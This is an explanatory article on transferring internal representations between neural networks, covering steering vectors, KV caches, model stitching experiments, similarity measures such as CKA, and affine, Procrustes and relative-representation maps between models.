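# Transferring internal representations between neural networks: model stitching, steering vectors and compressed embeddings

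## What does it mean to move a representation from one network to another?

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, called a vector, multiplies and adds, and passes a new vector to the next layer. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called an activation, or hidden state. Activations contain much of the information the network has extracted from its input, such as whether a review is favourable or which country a sentence is about.

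Transferring a representation means taking an internal vector from one network, the source model, and using it in another, the target model. A detector built for one model might then work on its successor. A model might not need to process a long document that another model has already processed. Two AI agents working on a task might exchange vectors instead of sentences. Transfer is difficult because the numbers in these vectors have no shared meaning across models. The 300th number in one model's vector is unrelated to the 300th number in another's, even when the two models give the same answers.

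### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. When one is given the unfinished sentence "The kettle is too hot to", a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. A token's row is its embedding, the earliest vector one can extract from the model. The embedding depends only on the token, so "hot" has the same embedding in a sentence about kettles as in one about peppers.

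From there on each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It then compares the query at "hot" with the keys of "hot" and every token before it, gives close matches large weights, and adds the weighted sum of those tokens' values to the stream at "hot". This is how information about the kettle gets into the vector for "hot". The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately and adds its result to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "to" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become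 probabilities for the next word, with "touch" presumably among the more likely.

One can extract the residual stream after any layer. Another candidate is the KV cache, a by-product of attention. Tokens attend only backwards, so the keys and values of tokens already processed don't change when new tokens arrive, and the model stores them in this cache. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how AI agents exchange internal states, separates two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it produces one token at a time and adds to the cache. The cache is large, since a thousand tokens in a model with 32 layers produce 32,000 sets of keys and values, but it holds everything that later tokens can attend to.

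The fourth vector comes from a different kind of model, a retrieval model, which turns a whole document into a single embedding, often by averaging the final vectors of all its tokens. Training moves the vectors of a question and a document that answers it close together, so a search system can find documents by comparing vectors. The word "embedding" can therefore mean either a row in a lookup table or a vector that summarizes a document, depending on the context.

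### Concepts as directions

Nobody can read an activation of several thousand numbers one number at a time. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Directions, which are arrows in activation space, have proved more useful. The simplest way to find one is to record a network's activations at a fixed layer for two sets of text, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used Yelp reviews, half of them positive. With such reviews, subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives an arrow from "negative" to "positive".

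The arrow has two uses. As a probe it reads: multiply it with a new activation, coordinate by coordinate, add up the products, and a high total suggests a positive review. As a steering vector it writes: add it to the activations while the model runs, and the output shifts towards praise. (The best arrow for reading is usually not quite the best one for writing, Sadeghi and Becker found.)

Researchers have found such directions for many concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. The best known is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it made the model mention the bridge in its answers.

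Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong hypothesis has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and other models represent the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. Researchers also searched two models for directions representing relations whose terms rarely appear together in text, such as company and chief executive, and found none. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false", but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range.

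How accurately a probe can read a concept from a network also depends on how the concept is defined. In a network trained on records of Othello games, simple probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. With the labels changed to "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%.

All this limits what one can expect of a transferred direction. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal. Transferring it may therefore transfer only part of the concept. Days of the week are represented in a circle, so no single direction can be transferred for them. A map that transfers whole activations would still transfer the circle, though it might distort it into an ellipse.

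### Why the numbers cannot simply be copied

The most obvious obstacles are differences in size. Models differ in width, the number of coordinates in the residual stream. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, gives the hypothetical example of a Persian cat that one image network encodes in 512 numbers and another in 2,048, with no rule for which of the 2,048 slots the 512 should fill. Models also differ in depth. Sadeghi and Becker compared a LLaMA and a Qwen model, each with 32 layers, with a 48-layer Gemma model, so they matched layers by relative depth, pairing layer 14 in the shorter models with layer 21 in Gemma. The scale of the numbers differs too. Among texts of the same kind, the average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, which means that Gemma's numbers spread several hundred times as widely and a push that is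 large in LLaMA would be negligible in Gemma.

Differences between tokenizers also make it harder to match vectors across models. If "kettle" is one token for one model and two for another, the vectors don't match one to one. A common solution is to use each model's vector at the last token of a text, when both models have processed the same words.

Copying fails even when two networks have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the random seed used to generate their initial weights. A made-up example with two coordinates shows why.

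| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (−2, 6) |
| dog | (3, 2) | (−4, 6) |
| lorry | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The three points form a triangle of the same shape in both networks, although their coordinates look unrelated. Rotating network A's triangle a quarter turn anticlockwise and doubling its size gives network B's. Cat and dog are 1 apart in A and 2 apart in B, while cat and lorry are 2 apart in A and 4 apart in B. Any question about relative position, such as which animal is nearer the lorry, has the same answer in both.

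Copying a direction causes a similar problem. In A, the arrow from cat to dog is (0, 1). Adding it to B's cat gives (−2, 7), which is no nearer to B's dog, because in B the arrow moves the point along the direction from lorry to cat. If the arrow is first rotated and doubled in length, it becomes (−2, 0), which leads from B's cat exactly to B's dog.

Real networks behave much like this. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) repeatedly trained an autoencoder on pictures of handwritten digits. An autoencoder squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. Here the middle layer had only two numbers, so the whole space can be plotted on a page. Each run gave different coordinates but roughly the same distances between points. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) reports that angles stay the same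 across runs, given the same data and modelling choices. Moschella cautions that the match holds only where the data lie, so there is no reason to expect unusual inputs to line up.

Ferrando and colleagues show that if a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, the vector in between can be rotated by any amount without changing the output, as long as the second matrix undoes the rotation. The training loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't favor one rotation over another. A nonlinear step that acts on each coordinate separately, like the one in a feed-forward block, removes this freedom to rotate. To align two independently trained transformers, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore uses one rotation for the residual stream but reorders the individual neurons and attention heads. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer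 Residual Stream* reports that the residual stream's axes are not wholly arbitrary in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) measured the mismatch between nine versions of the small open language model Pythia-70m that differ only in their random seeds. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In all but the earliest layers, an autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed another version's activations less accurately than guessing the average activation every time. Fitting one rotation for each pair of models at each layer raised the variance explained to 85–99%. These rotations were about as far from no rotation as random ones would be (a distance of 31.99, compared with 32.00 expected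 by chance).

Even after rotation, the activations of the same dictionary entry in two models were only loosely correlated, with averages of 0.25 to 0.44. McCann also reports that the dictionaries' directions matched closely before any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with a random rotation of the whole space. The result needs to be replicated on models much larger than 70 million parameters. It seems fairly safe to conclude that copying fails outright, but the evidence that a single rotation fixes it is weaker.

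### What people move, and where it goes in

Four kinds of object make the journey in practice.

| What moves | Where it enters the target | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A whole activation | The residual stream at a chosen layer, or the target's later layers by way of a small trained stitching layer | Joining parts of two networks; passing on intermediate results |
| A direction | The residual stream, as an added steering vector; a probe only reads the stream and adds nothing | Reusing a control or a detector without building it again |
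| A compressed document | The input, among the token embeddings | Supplying retrieved text at a fraction of its length |
| A KV cache | The attention layers, as if the target had processed the text itself | Avoiding a second reading; handing context to another agent |

The usual translator for activations is an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. It can rotate, stretch, skew and shift activations, and change their number of coordinates. Researchers fit it on activations that both models compute for the same texts. Sadeghi and Becker point out that translating a steering vector requires only the matrix, because a direction is a difference between two points and adding the fixed vector shifts both points equally.

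A small trained network called a projector converts a document embedding into a soft token. This is a vector that sits among the token embeddings but corresponds to no word, and the target network's attention processes it like any other token. A KV cache is harder to translate because it has contents at every layer. Unless the source and target are copies of the same model, someone must choose which source layer feeds which target layer.

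When the two models are working on a task together, the source is called the sender, the target is called the receiver, and the exchange of vectors is called latent communication. Liu stresses the drawback that people can't read the vectors as they could read text messages between agents.

### Three standards of success

Researchers who say a representation "transferred" may mean that the mapped vector resembles the target network's own representation, that the target's behaviour changed, or that the change depended on the specific content sent. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

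Resemblance is the easiest to measure, by mapping the source network's activation into the target's representation space and checking how close it comes to what the target computes for the same input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish similarity of representations from similarity of outputs. Similar representations can lead to different outputs, perhaps because the later layers depend on a small component that barely affects the similarity score, and networks with quite different representations can give the same outputs, particularly on easy inputs.

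A change in behaviour shows that a transferred vector has some effect, but not that it has the intended one, since almost any sufficiently large push will change what a model does. In McCann's experiments, steering vectors from one Pythia model pointed the wrong way when put into the others without rotation, yet they shifted the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did in the original model. This measure reflects only the size of the shift, not whether it was towards the intended concept.

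To show that the content mattered, an experiment needs comparisons in which only the content changes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) steers one model with vectors mapped from another, for concepts not used to fit the map. It compares the effect with that of the target model's own vector, which shows what a good transfer should achieve, and with that of a random direction. It also tests a rotation that has the same mathematical form as the real map but is fitted on shuffled pairs, so that "cat" in one model is paired with an unrelated word in the other.

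For messages between models, the equivalent control is a mismatched message, made of vectors the sender produced for a different question. If the receiver does just as well with this message, the improvement did not come from information about the question it was answering. The extra positions in the input may have helped, or the vectors may have steered the receiver towards the task's format.

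## How are two networks stitched together, and what does success prove?

Model stitching joins the early layers of a source model to the later layers of a target model, with a small trainable layer in between. If the hybrid works about as well as the intact target, the source's activations must contain what the target's later layers need, in a form that the small layer can convert. Researchers have used the method to build hybrid networks, but mostly to test whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way. Results until about 2021 suggested that they do, but several later experiments have also stitched together networks that have almost nothing in common.

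### The procedure

Suppose both networks sort small photographs into ten classes. A researcher picks a layer i in the source and a layer j in the target (usually the same layer, if the architectures match) and then:

1. freezes all the weights of both networks;
2. runs a photograph through the source as far as layer i;
3. passes the activation through the stitching layer, which outputs a vector of the size that the target's layer j produces;
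4. feeds that vector to the target's remaining layers, which classify the photograph;
5. adjusts the stitching layer, and nothing else, to reduce the classification error, and repeats this over the training set;
6. measures the hybrid's error on new photographs and compares it with the intact target's.

The stitching layer has to be weak, or it could learn the task by itself. In a convolutional image network, an activation is a grid of positions with a vector at each one. The usual stitch is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position, so it can mix the numbers within a vector but can't move information between positions. The equivalent for a transformer is a single affine map that acts on each token's vector separately. In ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, the stitch has roughly 4,000 to 260,000 weights, depending on the layer.

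Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the final comparison into a number, the stitching penalty. Write *head* for the source up to layer i, *tail* for the target after layer j, and L for the loss, such as the error rate on test images. Then

penalty = min over *s* of L(*tail* ∘ *s* ∘ *head*) − L(*target*)

where *s* ranges over the permitted stitching layers and ∘ means that each function takes as input the output of the one to its right. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing the target's early layers with the source's costs 3 points of accuracy. Zero or less means that the source's early layers serve the target at least as well as its own. Training may miss the best stitch, so the measured penalty tends to overstate the true one.

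Bansal and colleagues present this as a compromise between two tests that don't work. Connecting the source without a stitching layer fails even when the networks are identical except for the order of their neurons. Retraining all of the target's later layers is too permissive, because they can learn to use almost any input, including the output of an untrained network. To check that their own stitches weren't powerful enough to do this, Bansal and colleagues stitched in a source with random weights. The penalty was high, especially when the cut came late in the network.

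### What the first experiments found

The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They replaced the first layers of AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, with those of three other networks. One had also been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, another on Places, a collection of scenes, and the third on a mixture of the two. They trained the stitching layers on ImageNet and measured how often each hybrid's first guess was wrong. Intact AlexNet's first guess was wrong 43% of the time.

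| Cut after convolutional layer | Source trained on ImageNet | Source trained on both | Source trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a stitching layer, the error was over 99%, about the same as guessing. Adding one made the first two layers nearly interchangeable, whatever the source network had been trained on, but the fifth layer of the Places network was a poor substitute for AlexNet's. Even the worst hybrid did far better than chance. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers compute generic descriptions of an image and later ones specialize in the task.

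Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations (the "Anna Karenina" picture, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike) or each develop their own, incompatible with the others (the "snowflakes" picture). Their results favored the Anna Karenina picture. They trained pairs of networks with different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The pairs included ResNets of several widths and depths and a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. Joining a pair at any layer lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. Stitching networks trained on ImageNet without labels (apart from a final linear classifier) to one trained with labels lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points.

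Bansal and colleagues also trained some source networks less well than the target. One had learned only to tell animals from objects, yet the first half of its layers worked about as well in a ten-class network as that network's own layers. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved one trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, though not the reverse. The researchers took this to mean that more data and larger size produce better versions of the same representation.

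In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) independently found much the same in three kinds of convolutional network. They built "Frankenstein networks" from pairs that differed only in their random seeds, and measured accuracy as a percentage of the target network's. ResNet-20 hybrids came close to 100% at most layers. The worst stitches, after the first convolution, still reached 80%.

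### Stitching compared with similarity indices

A similarity index compares two sets of activations directly, which takes much less compute than training a layer. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Given a set of images, CKA measures how similar each pair of images is in one network's activations, does the same for the other network, and scores the agreement from 0 to 1. Rotating either space leaves the score unchanged.

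Bansal and colleagues objected that a similarity index such as CKA gives equal weight to features the network doesn't use. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every activation lowers CKA, although nothing useful has changed and a stitching layer can discard them. Rearranging the positions in an image's activation leaves CKA unchanged but destroys the spatial layout that later layers need. An index is also symmetric, so it can show that two representations differ but not that one is better. The difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9 is hard to interpret, whereas 3 points of accuracy is easy to understand. In one comparison of networks trained with and without labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

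Csiszárik and colleagues showed that CKA and stitching accuracy can diverge widely. They stitched a network to itself, starting with a stitching layer that changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. By comparison, the separately trained ResNets they stitched together had an average CKA of about 0.92.

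Csiszárik and colleagues intended this as a warning about CKA, but one can also read it as a warning about stitching, because the stitching layer had changed the activations a great deal and the accuracy didn't reveal it. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA. Good alignment therefore limits the error, but their experiment shows that a stitched network can perform well without good alignment.

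Bansal and colleagues counted the asymmetry of stitching as an advantage, but it also limits what a single stitch can prove. A source that contains everything the target uses will stitch well into it, even if the source also contains much more. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore requires good stitches in both directions before calling two representations functionally similar.

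### Late layers fit into early ones

Bansal and colleagues stitched only corresponding layers, for example by feeding the output of one network's third block into the layers after another network's third block. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers each, on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block to every block for all 256 ordered pairs of networks. If stitching measures similarity, each layer should fit best near the same relative depth in the other network and badly elsewhere.

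A layer of the source could replace any layer of the target at the same relative depth or earlier. An activation from near the end of the source could enter near the start of the target, pass through most of its layers, and still be classified correctly close to 90% of the time. Stitches from early layers into late ones did worse. Random networks mostly failed, as expected.

Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Late layers may retain more of the image than people had thought, or at least retain the class, which may be all that the stitch needs to pass on. Or the stitching layer may have been "hacking" the target by producing activations unlike any the target normally computes, but that happen to trigger the right answer.

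To test for hacking, they trained a second set of stitches to imitate the target's own activations, then compared both sets' outputs with those activations. They expected the task-trained stitches' outputs to be further away by many orders of magnitude. The outputs were typically further away, but by much less than that, and they called the result inconclusive. The imitating stitches also gave poor accuracy, even after 30 passes through the data, compared with four for the task-trained ones.

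### Solving the task or matching the target

This difference between the two ways of training a stitch became the subject of Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. For an image x with correct label y, let t(x) be the activation that the intact target computes at layer j. The two methods choose the stitching layer *s* as follows:

- Task-loss matching minimizes the average of loss(*tail*(*s*(*head*(x))), y), so only the final answer counts.
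- Direct matching minimizes the average distance ‖*s*(*head*(x)) − t(x)‖, so only resemblance to the target's own activation counts. It needs no labels, and for an affine stitch one can calculate the solution (for squared distances) without any gradual training.

Direct matching and task-loss matching can give different maps, as the made-up networks A and B from the previous section show. In A, the first number is 3 for the cat and the dog and 1 for the lorry. In B, the second number is 6 for both animals and 2 for the lorry. Suppose that B's later layers separate animals from vehicles by checking whether the second number is above 4. Direct matching gives the quarter turn and doubling, which reproduces B's own vectors exactly. Task-loss matching could just as well give the map that turns (x, y) into (0, 60x − 120). The cat and the dog both become (0, 60) and the lorry becomes (0, −60). B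 classifies all three correctly, but it never produces vectors like these itself, and the map has removed the difference between the cat and the dog.

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with different seeds, and tested each method with two simple checks. Each layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the corresponding layer in another network of the same architecture. The table shows how often each method identified the right layer. Direct matching appears twice, scored once by the accuracy of the hybrid and once by the distance that remains between the activations after the stitch is fitted.

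| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different networks, ResNet | Different networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

Under task-loss matching, another layer often scored higher as a substitute for a given layer than that layer itself did. Near-ties probably account for some of this, since tiny differences decide the ranking when almost every stitch scores close to 100%. A bad starting point can't explain the failures, because Balogh and Jelasity began task-loss training from the direct-matching solution, which leaves the activations unchanged when a layer is stitched to itself, and training moved away from it.

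They then trained a detector for each layer of the target to distinguish the activations produced by ordinary CIFAR-10 images from those produced by unrelated images, and ran it on the stitched activations. With task-loss matching, the detector could usually tell the stitched activations from the target's normal ones, in most cases perfectly. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or their counterparts. With direct matching, the activations looked abnormal only when the stitch gave low accuracy. This is much better evidence for the hacking hypothesis than Hernandez and colleagues had found.

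Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, followed by a check of the hybrid's accuracy. They would reserve task-loss matching for negative results, reasoning that if even this lenient method fails, the two layers probably differ.

Direct matching has the opposite weakness. It treats all errors of a given size alike, whether or not the target's later layers are sensitive to them. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it ruined accuracy at several layers where task-loss matching succeeded. In a related 2014 experiment on undoing image flips, Lenc and Vedaldi found that, from the third layer on, the maps that reconstructed activations most closely did not give the best classification. Between separately trained transformers, using the hybrid's accuracy under direct matching to identify the corresponding layer worked only slightly more often than guessing. Direct matching is clearly a safer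 test of similarity than task-loss matching, but a low score is hard to interpret.

### Stitching in birdsong and noise

Stitching can also succeed between networks that rely on different information, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They gave handwritten digits colored backgrounds. They trained one network to recognize the digit while the color varied at random, and another to recognize the color while the digit varied at random. They then trained the stitch on images in which every digit had its own color. The color network stitched successfully into the digit network at every layer they tried, and the hybrid was more accurate than the digit network alone.

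The color network might have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on plain patches of color into one trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the stitch using only color patches. The digit network scored 99% on its own task, and the hybrid scored 100% on matching colors to classes.

Next they replaced the source network with random clusters. They picked a random vector for each class, scattered random points around it, and fed these points through a stitching layer into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two positions, but between 97% and 100% from the third position on, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs. They also stitched an ImageNet network into a network trained to recognize ten species of bird by their song. When the two were joined just before the final classifier,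 the hybrid sorted ten classes of photograph with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for the birdsong network on birdsong. Accuracy fell to 15% when they were joined at the first block.

Some of these tests are very far from normal stitching, because the target ends up doing a task it never learned. The noise results are also less surprising than they sound, because each cluster was built to match a class and the stitch only has to send it to the right output. Smith and colleagues think ordinary stitching also succeeds largely because trained networks sort their inputs into well-separated clusters, whatever information they use to do it. When they spread the noise more widely so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. Their account also explains why the random-network control in the earlier studies didn't catch the problem. That control shows that the stitch can't create clusters from untrained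 activations, but a trained source already provides them.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that stitching reveals which of two representations is better. Stitching the color network into the digit network raised accuracy, and at some layers so did the reverse, which by that reasoning would make each representation better than the other.

### Testing what each network ignores

Smith and colleagues trained their stitches on the task, but their criticism also applies to direct matching. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, added small pixels to CIFAR-10 images whose color gave away the class. A network trained on these images relied on the pixels so heavily that it did little better than chance without them. The researchers stitched this network into a normal one using several objectives, including direct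 matching and one that imitates the target's activations at every layer after the cut. In the deep layers, the two networks scored as highly similar under every objective.

They attribute the problem to the data used to train the stitch. In those images, the pixel and the picture always indicate the same class, so a stitch can map "red pixel" to the target's activation for "cat" without ever making an error. Exposing the difference requires images that the source network represents in the same way but the target network represents differently.

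Athanasiadis and colleagues make such images by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the source's activation at the cut nearly matches its activation for a real photograph of, say, a cat. If the source relies only on a colored pixel, the synthetic image needs to contain little more than that pixel. They then train the stitch on these synthetic images, using the target's own response to each as the goal, and test the hybrid on real ones. The stitch learns a useful map when both networks rely on the same features, because the target then also responds to the synthetic image as if it were a cat. Otherwise, the target's response has little to do with cats, and the learned map fails on real photographs.

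With this change, the measured similarity between the pixel-reading network and the normal one fell quickly to chance level, while the similarity between networks that differed only in their random seeds fell much less. The method also overturned a 2023 finding by Balogh and Jelasity that ordinary networks are functionally similar to robust ones, which are trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to an image. Under the stricter test, the two kinds differed noticeably, and pairs of robust networks were more alike than any other pairing.

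No objective worked best across architectures, and those that gave the highest similarity scores also tended to exploit cues that neither network had learned to use. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true functional similarity to check these methods against. Like Balogh and Jelasity, they rely instead on cases where the right answer seems obvious.

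### Stitching large vision models

None of this need matter to someone who only wants a working hybrid. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large vision transformers that differ in both training data and method. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and SigLIP2 from images paired with text. They tested on fMoW, a difficult satellite-image classification task. Simple classifiers trained on each model's final features scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2.

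Here both standard methods had problems when the cut came early. Direct matching left only tiny errors at the join, but these could grow as they passed through the target's frozen layers. Task-loss matching did even worse. With the cut after layer 2 of 24, DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP2 scored 25.1%. Mai and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels back through so many frozen layers. They instead trained the stitch first to reproduce the target's final features and only then on the task, which raised the score to 51.7%. With the cut after layer 22, the same method scored 71.8%, well above what a simple classifier scored on either model.

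That comparison favors the hybrid, because its stitching layer has learned from the satellite images and is more powerful than an affine map (it has two layers with a nonlinear step between them). So Mai and colleagues inserted the same layer into each model on its own and trained it the same way. The hybrids still did better at every cut they tried, which suggests that the two models contribute different things. In practice, stitching lets two vision models share their early layers. In a system that answers questions about images, adding a second model this way gave 84% of the benefit of a complete second model for about 40% of the extra computation.

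It isn't clear how far the case against stitching applies outside image classification. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers, as did Athanasiadis and colleagues, and both studies mostly used ten classes. Naming one class out of ten takes about 3.3 bits of information, so a stitch can produce the right label while passing on almost nothing else about the image. A language model needs far more information than that from an activation to continue a passage for several sentences, and if a stitch passed on only a crude summary, the text would probably show it. Affine stitches between language models exist, but these studies didn't run the same tests on them.

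## How is a map between two models' activations fitted, and why should one exist?

A stitching layer trained on a task can pass on little more than the correct label, so researchers who want to transfer vectors between language models usually fit the map by direct matching, which uses ordinary regression to reproduce the target model's activations. It is less obvious why a simple map should exist between two separately trained models. The best-known explanation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, has lost some support since 2024.

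### Ridge regression

Run a text through both models and record the activation at its last token: x from a layer of the source and y from a layer of the target. After doing this for many texts, choose the matrix W and the offset b that minimize

Σ ‖Wx + b − y‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over the texts. The first term is the squared error of the map. The second discourages large entries in the matrix, and one sets its weight λ by trying several values on texts kept out of the fit. With λ at zero this is ordinary least squares, and otherwise it is ridge regression.

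To solve this, subtract each model's average activation from its vectors, then compute S = Σ xxᵀ, which records how the source's coordinates vary together, and C = Σ yxᵀ, which records how the target's coordinates vary with the source's. Then

W = C(S + λI)⁻¹ and b = ȳ − Wx̄

where I is the identity matrix and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages.

Here is a made-up case with two coordinates and three texts.

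| Text | Source activation | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

With λ at zero, we can work out W and b directly from the three texts. Text 1 has a source activation of zero, so its target activation is the offset b = (3, 1). Going from text 1 to text 2 adds 1 to the source's first coordinate and (0, 1) to the target, so the first column of W is (0, 1). Going from text 1 to text 3 adds 1 to the source's second coordinate and (−2, 0) to the target, so the second column is (−2, 0). The map sends (p, q) to (3 − 2q, 1 + p), and predicts that a fourth text at (1, 1) in the source will be at (1, 2) in the target.

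Only the fourth text would test the map. The matrix and offset contain six unknown numbers and the three texts supply six, so some map would have fitted perfectly whatever the target activations had been. In real models, an unpenalized affine map from 2,048 source coordinates can fit up to 2,049 texts exactly, even if the target vectors are random noise. Klabunde and colleagues report a related criticism of similarity measures that are unchanged by any invertible linear map. When there are more coordinates than examples, nearly any two sets of activations can count as equivalent under such measures. A good fit therefore counts as evidence only on texts that were not used to fit the map.

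The penalty makes the map less likely to fit noise, but it also shrinks the map. In the example, setting λ to 1/3 changes the −2 in the matrix to −1.25, the 1 to 0.625, and the two zeros to 0.25 and −0.125. The source direction (0, 1) now maps to a vector about 1.26 long instead of 2. A steering vector translated by a ridge map can therefore be too weak, and its strength must be retuned in the target model.

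### How much freedom to give the map

An affine map can stretch some directions more than others and flatten some entirely. Stricter maps fit less well, but when one does fit well, we learn more about the two models.

The strictest kind of map pairs each coordinate in one model with a single coordinate in the other. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which relabelings of the residual stream's coordinates leave a transformer's behaviour exactly unchanged. The answer depends on how the model normalizes each token's vector before each layer. Many current models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm, which allows the coordinates to be reordered and any of them to change sign, so coordinate 17 in one model may correspond to minus coordinate 203 in another. Sweeney scrambled models in a known way and tried to undo it. Matching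 coordinates by their correlation found only about half the pairs, because it missed every pair with a flipped sign. Ignoring the sign while matching, and restoring it afterwards, found them all.

This kind of matching failed between models pretrained separately, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Over the whole space, it predicted new activations less accurately than guessing the average, and only 0.5–3.1% of coordinates had a partner that stayed the same across different sets of prompts. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep the same coordinates, so copying a vector unchanged between them is a reasonable default.

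The next option is Procrustes analysis, which subtracts the averages and then minimizes Σ ‖Qx − y‖², where Q may only rotate or reflect. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of the same matrix C as before, C = UDVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and D only stretches. Dropping the stretch gives Q = UVᵀ. Because Q keeps all distances and angles, it can't erase the difference between a cat and a dog, whereas the task-trained stitch could.

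In the three-text example, no rotation fits exactly, even with uniform rescaling, because texts 2 and 3 are both 1 away from text 1 in the source but 1 and 2 away in the target. The best fit rotates the points by about 81 degrees, enlarges them by a factor of 1.52, and leaves 7.5% of the target's variance unexplained. Rotations fitted McCann's Pythia models about as well, but those models differed only in their random seeds. Klabunde and colleagues also report an argument that rotations are preferable in general because training is affected by how a space is stretched, so differences in stretch between two networks may be real.

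### Describing a point by its neighbours

Relative representations avoid fitting a map at all. Choose a set of inputs, called anchors, that both networks can process, and describe every other input by the cosine of the angle between its activation and each anchor's:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

In the made-up network A from the first section, the cat is at (3, 1), the dog at (3, 2) and the lorry at (1, 1). With the dog and the lorry as anchors, the cat's relative representation is (0.96, 0.89). In network B all three have different coordinates, but the cat's relative representation is the same, because rotating and enlarging a space doesn't change the angles in it.

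With this method, *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* joined an encoder for one language, such as English, to a decoder trained on another, such as French, without training a stitching layer. Moschella reports that the method also works for images, audio and graphs, and for generation and retrieval as well as classification. The two models' anchors must correspond but need not be identical. For example, a vision model can use an image as an anchor while a language model uses the image's caption.

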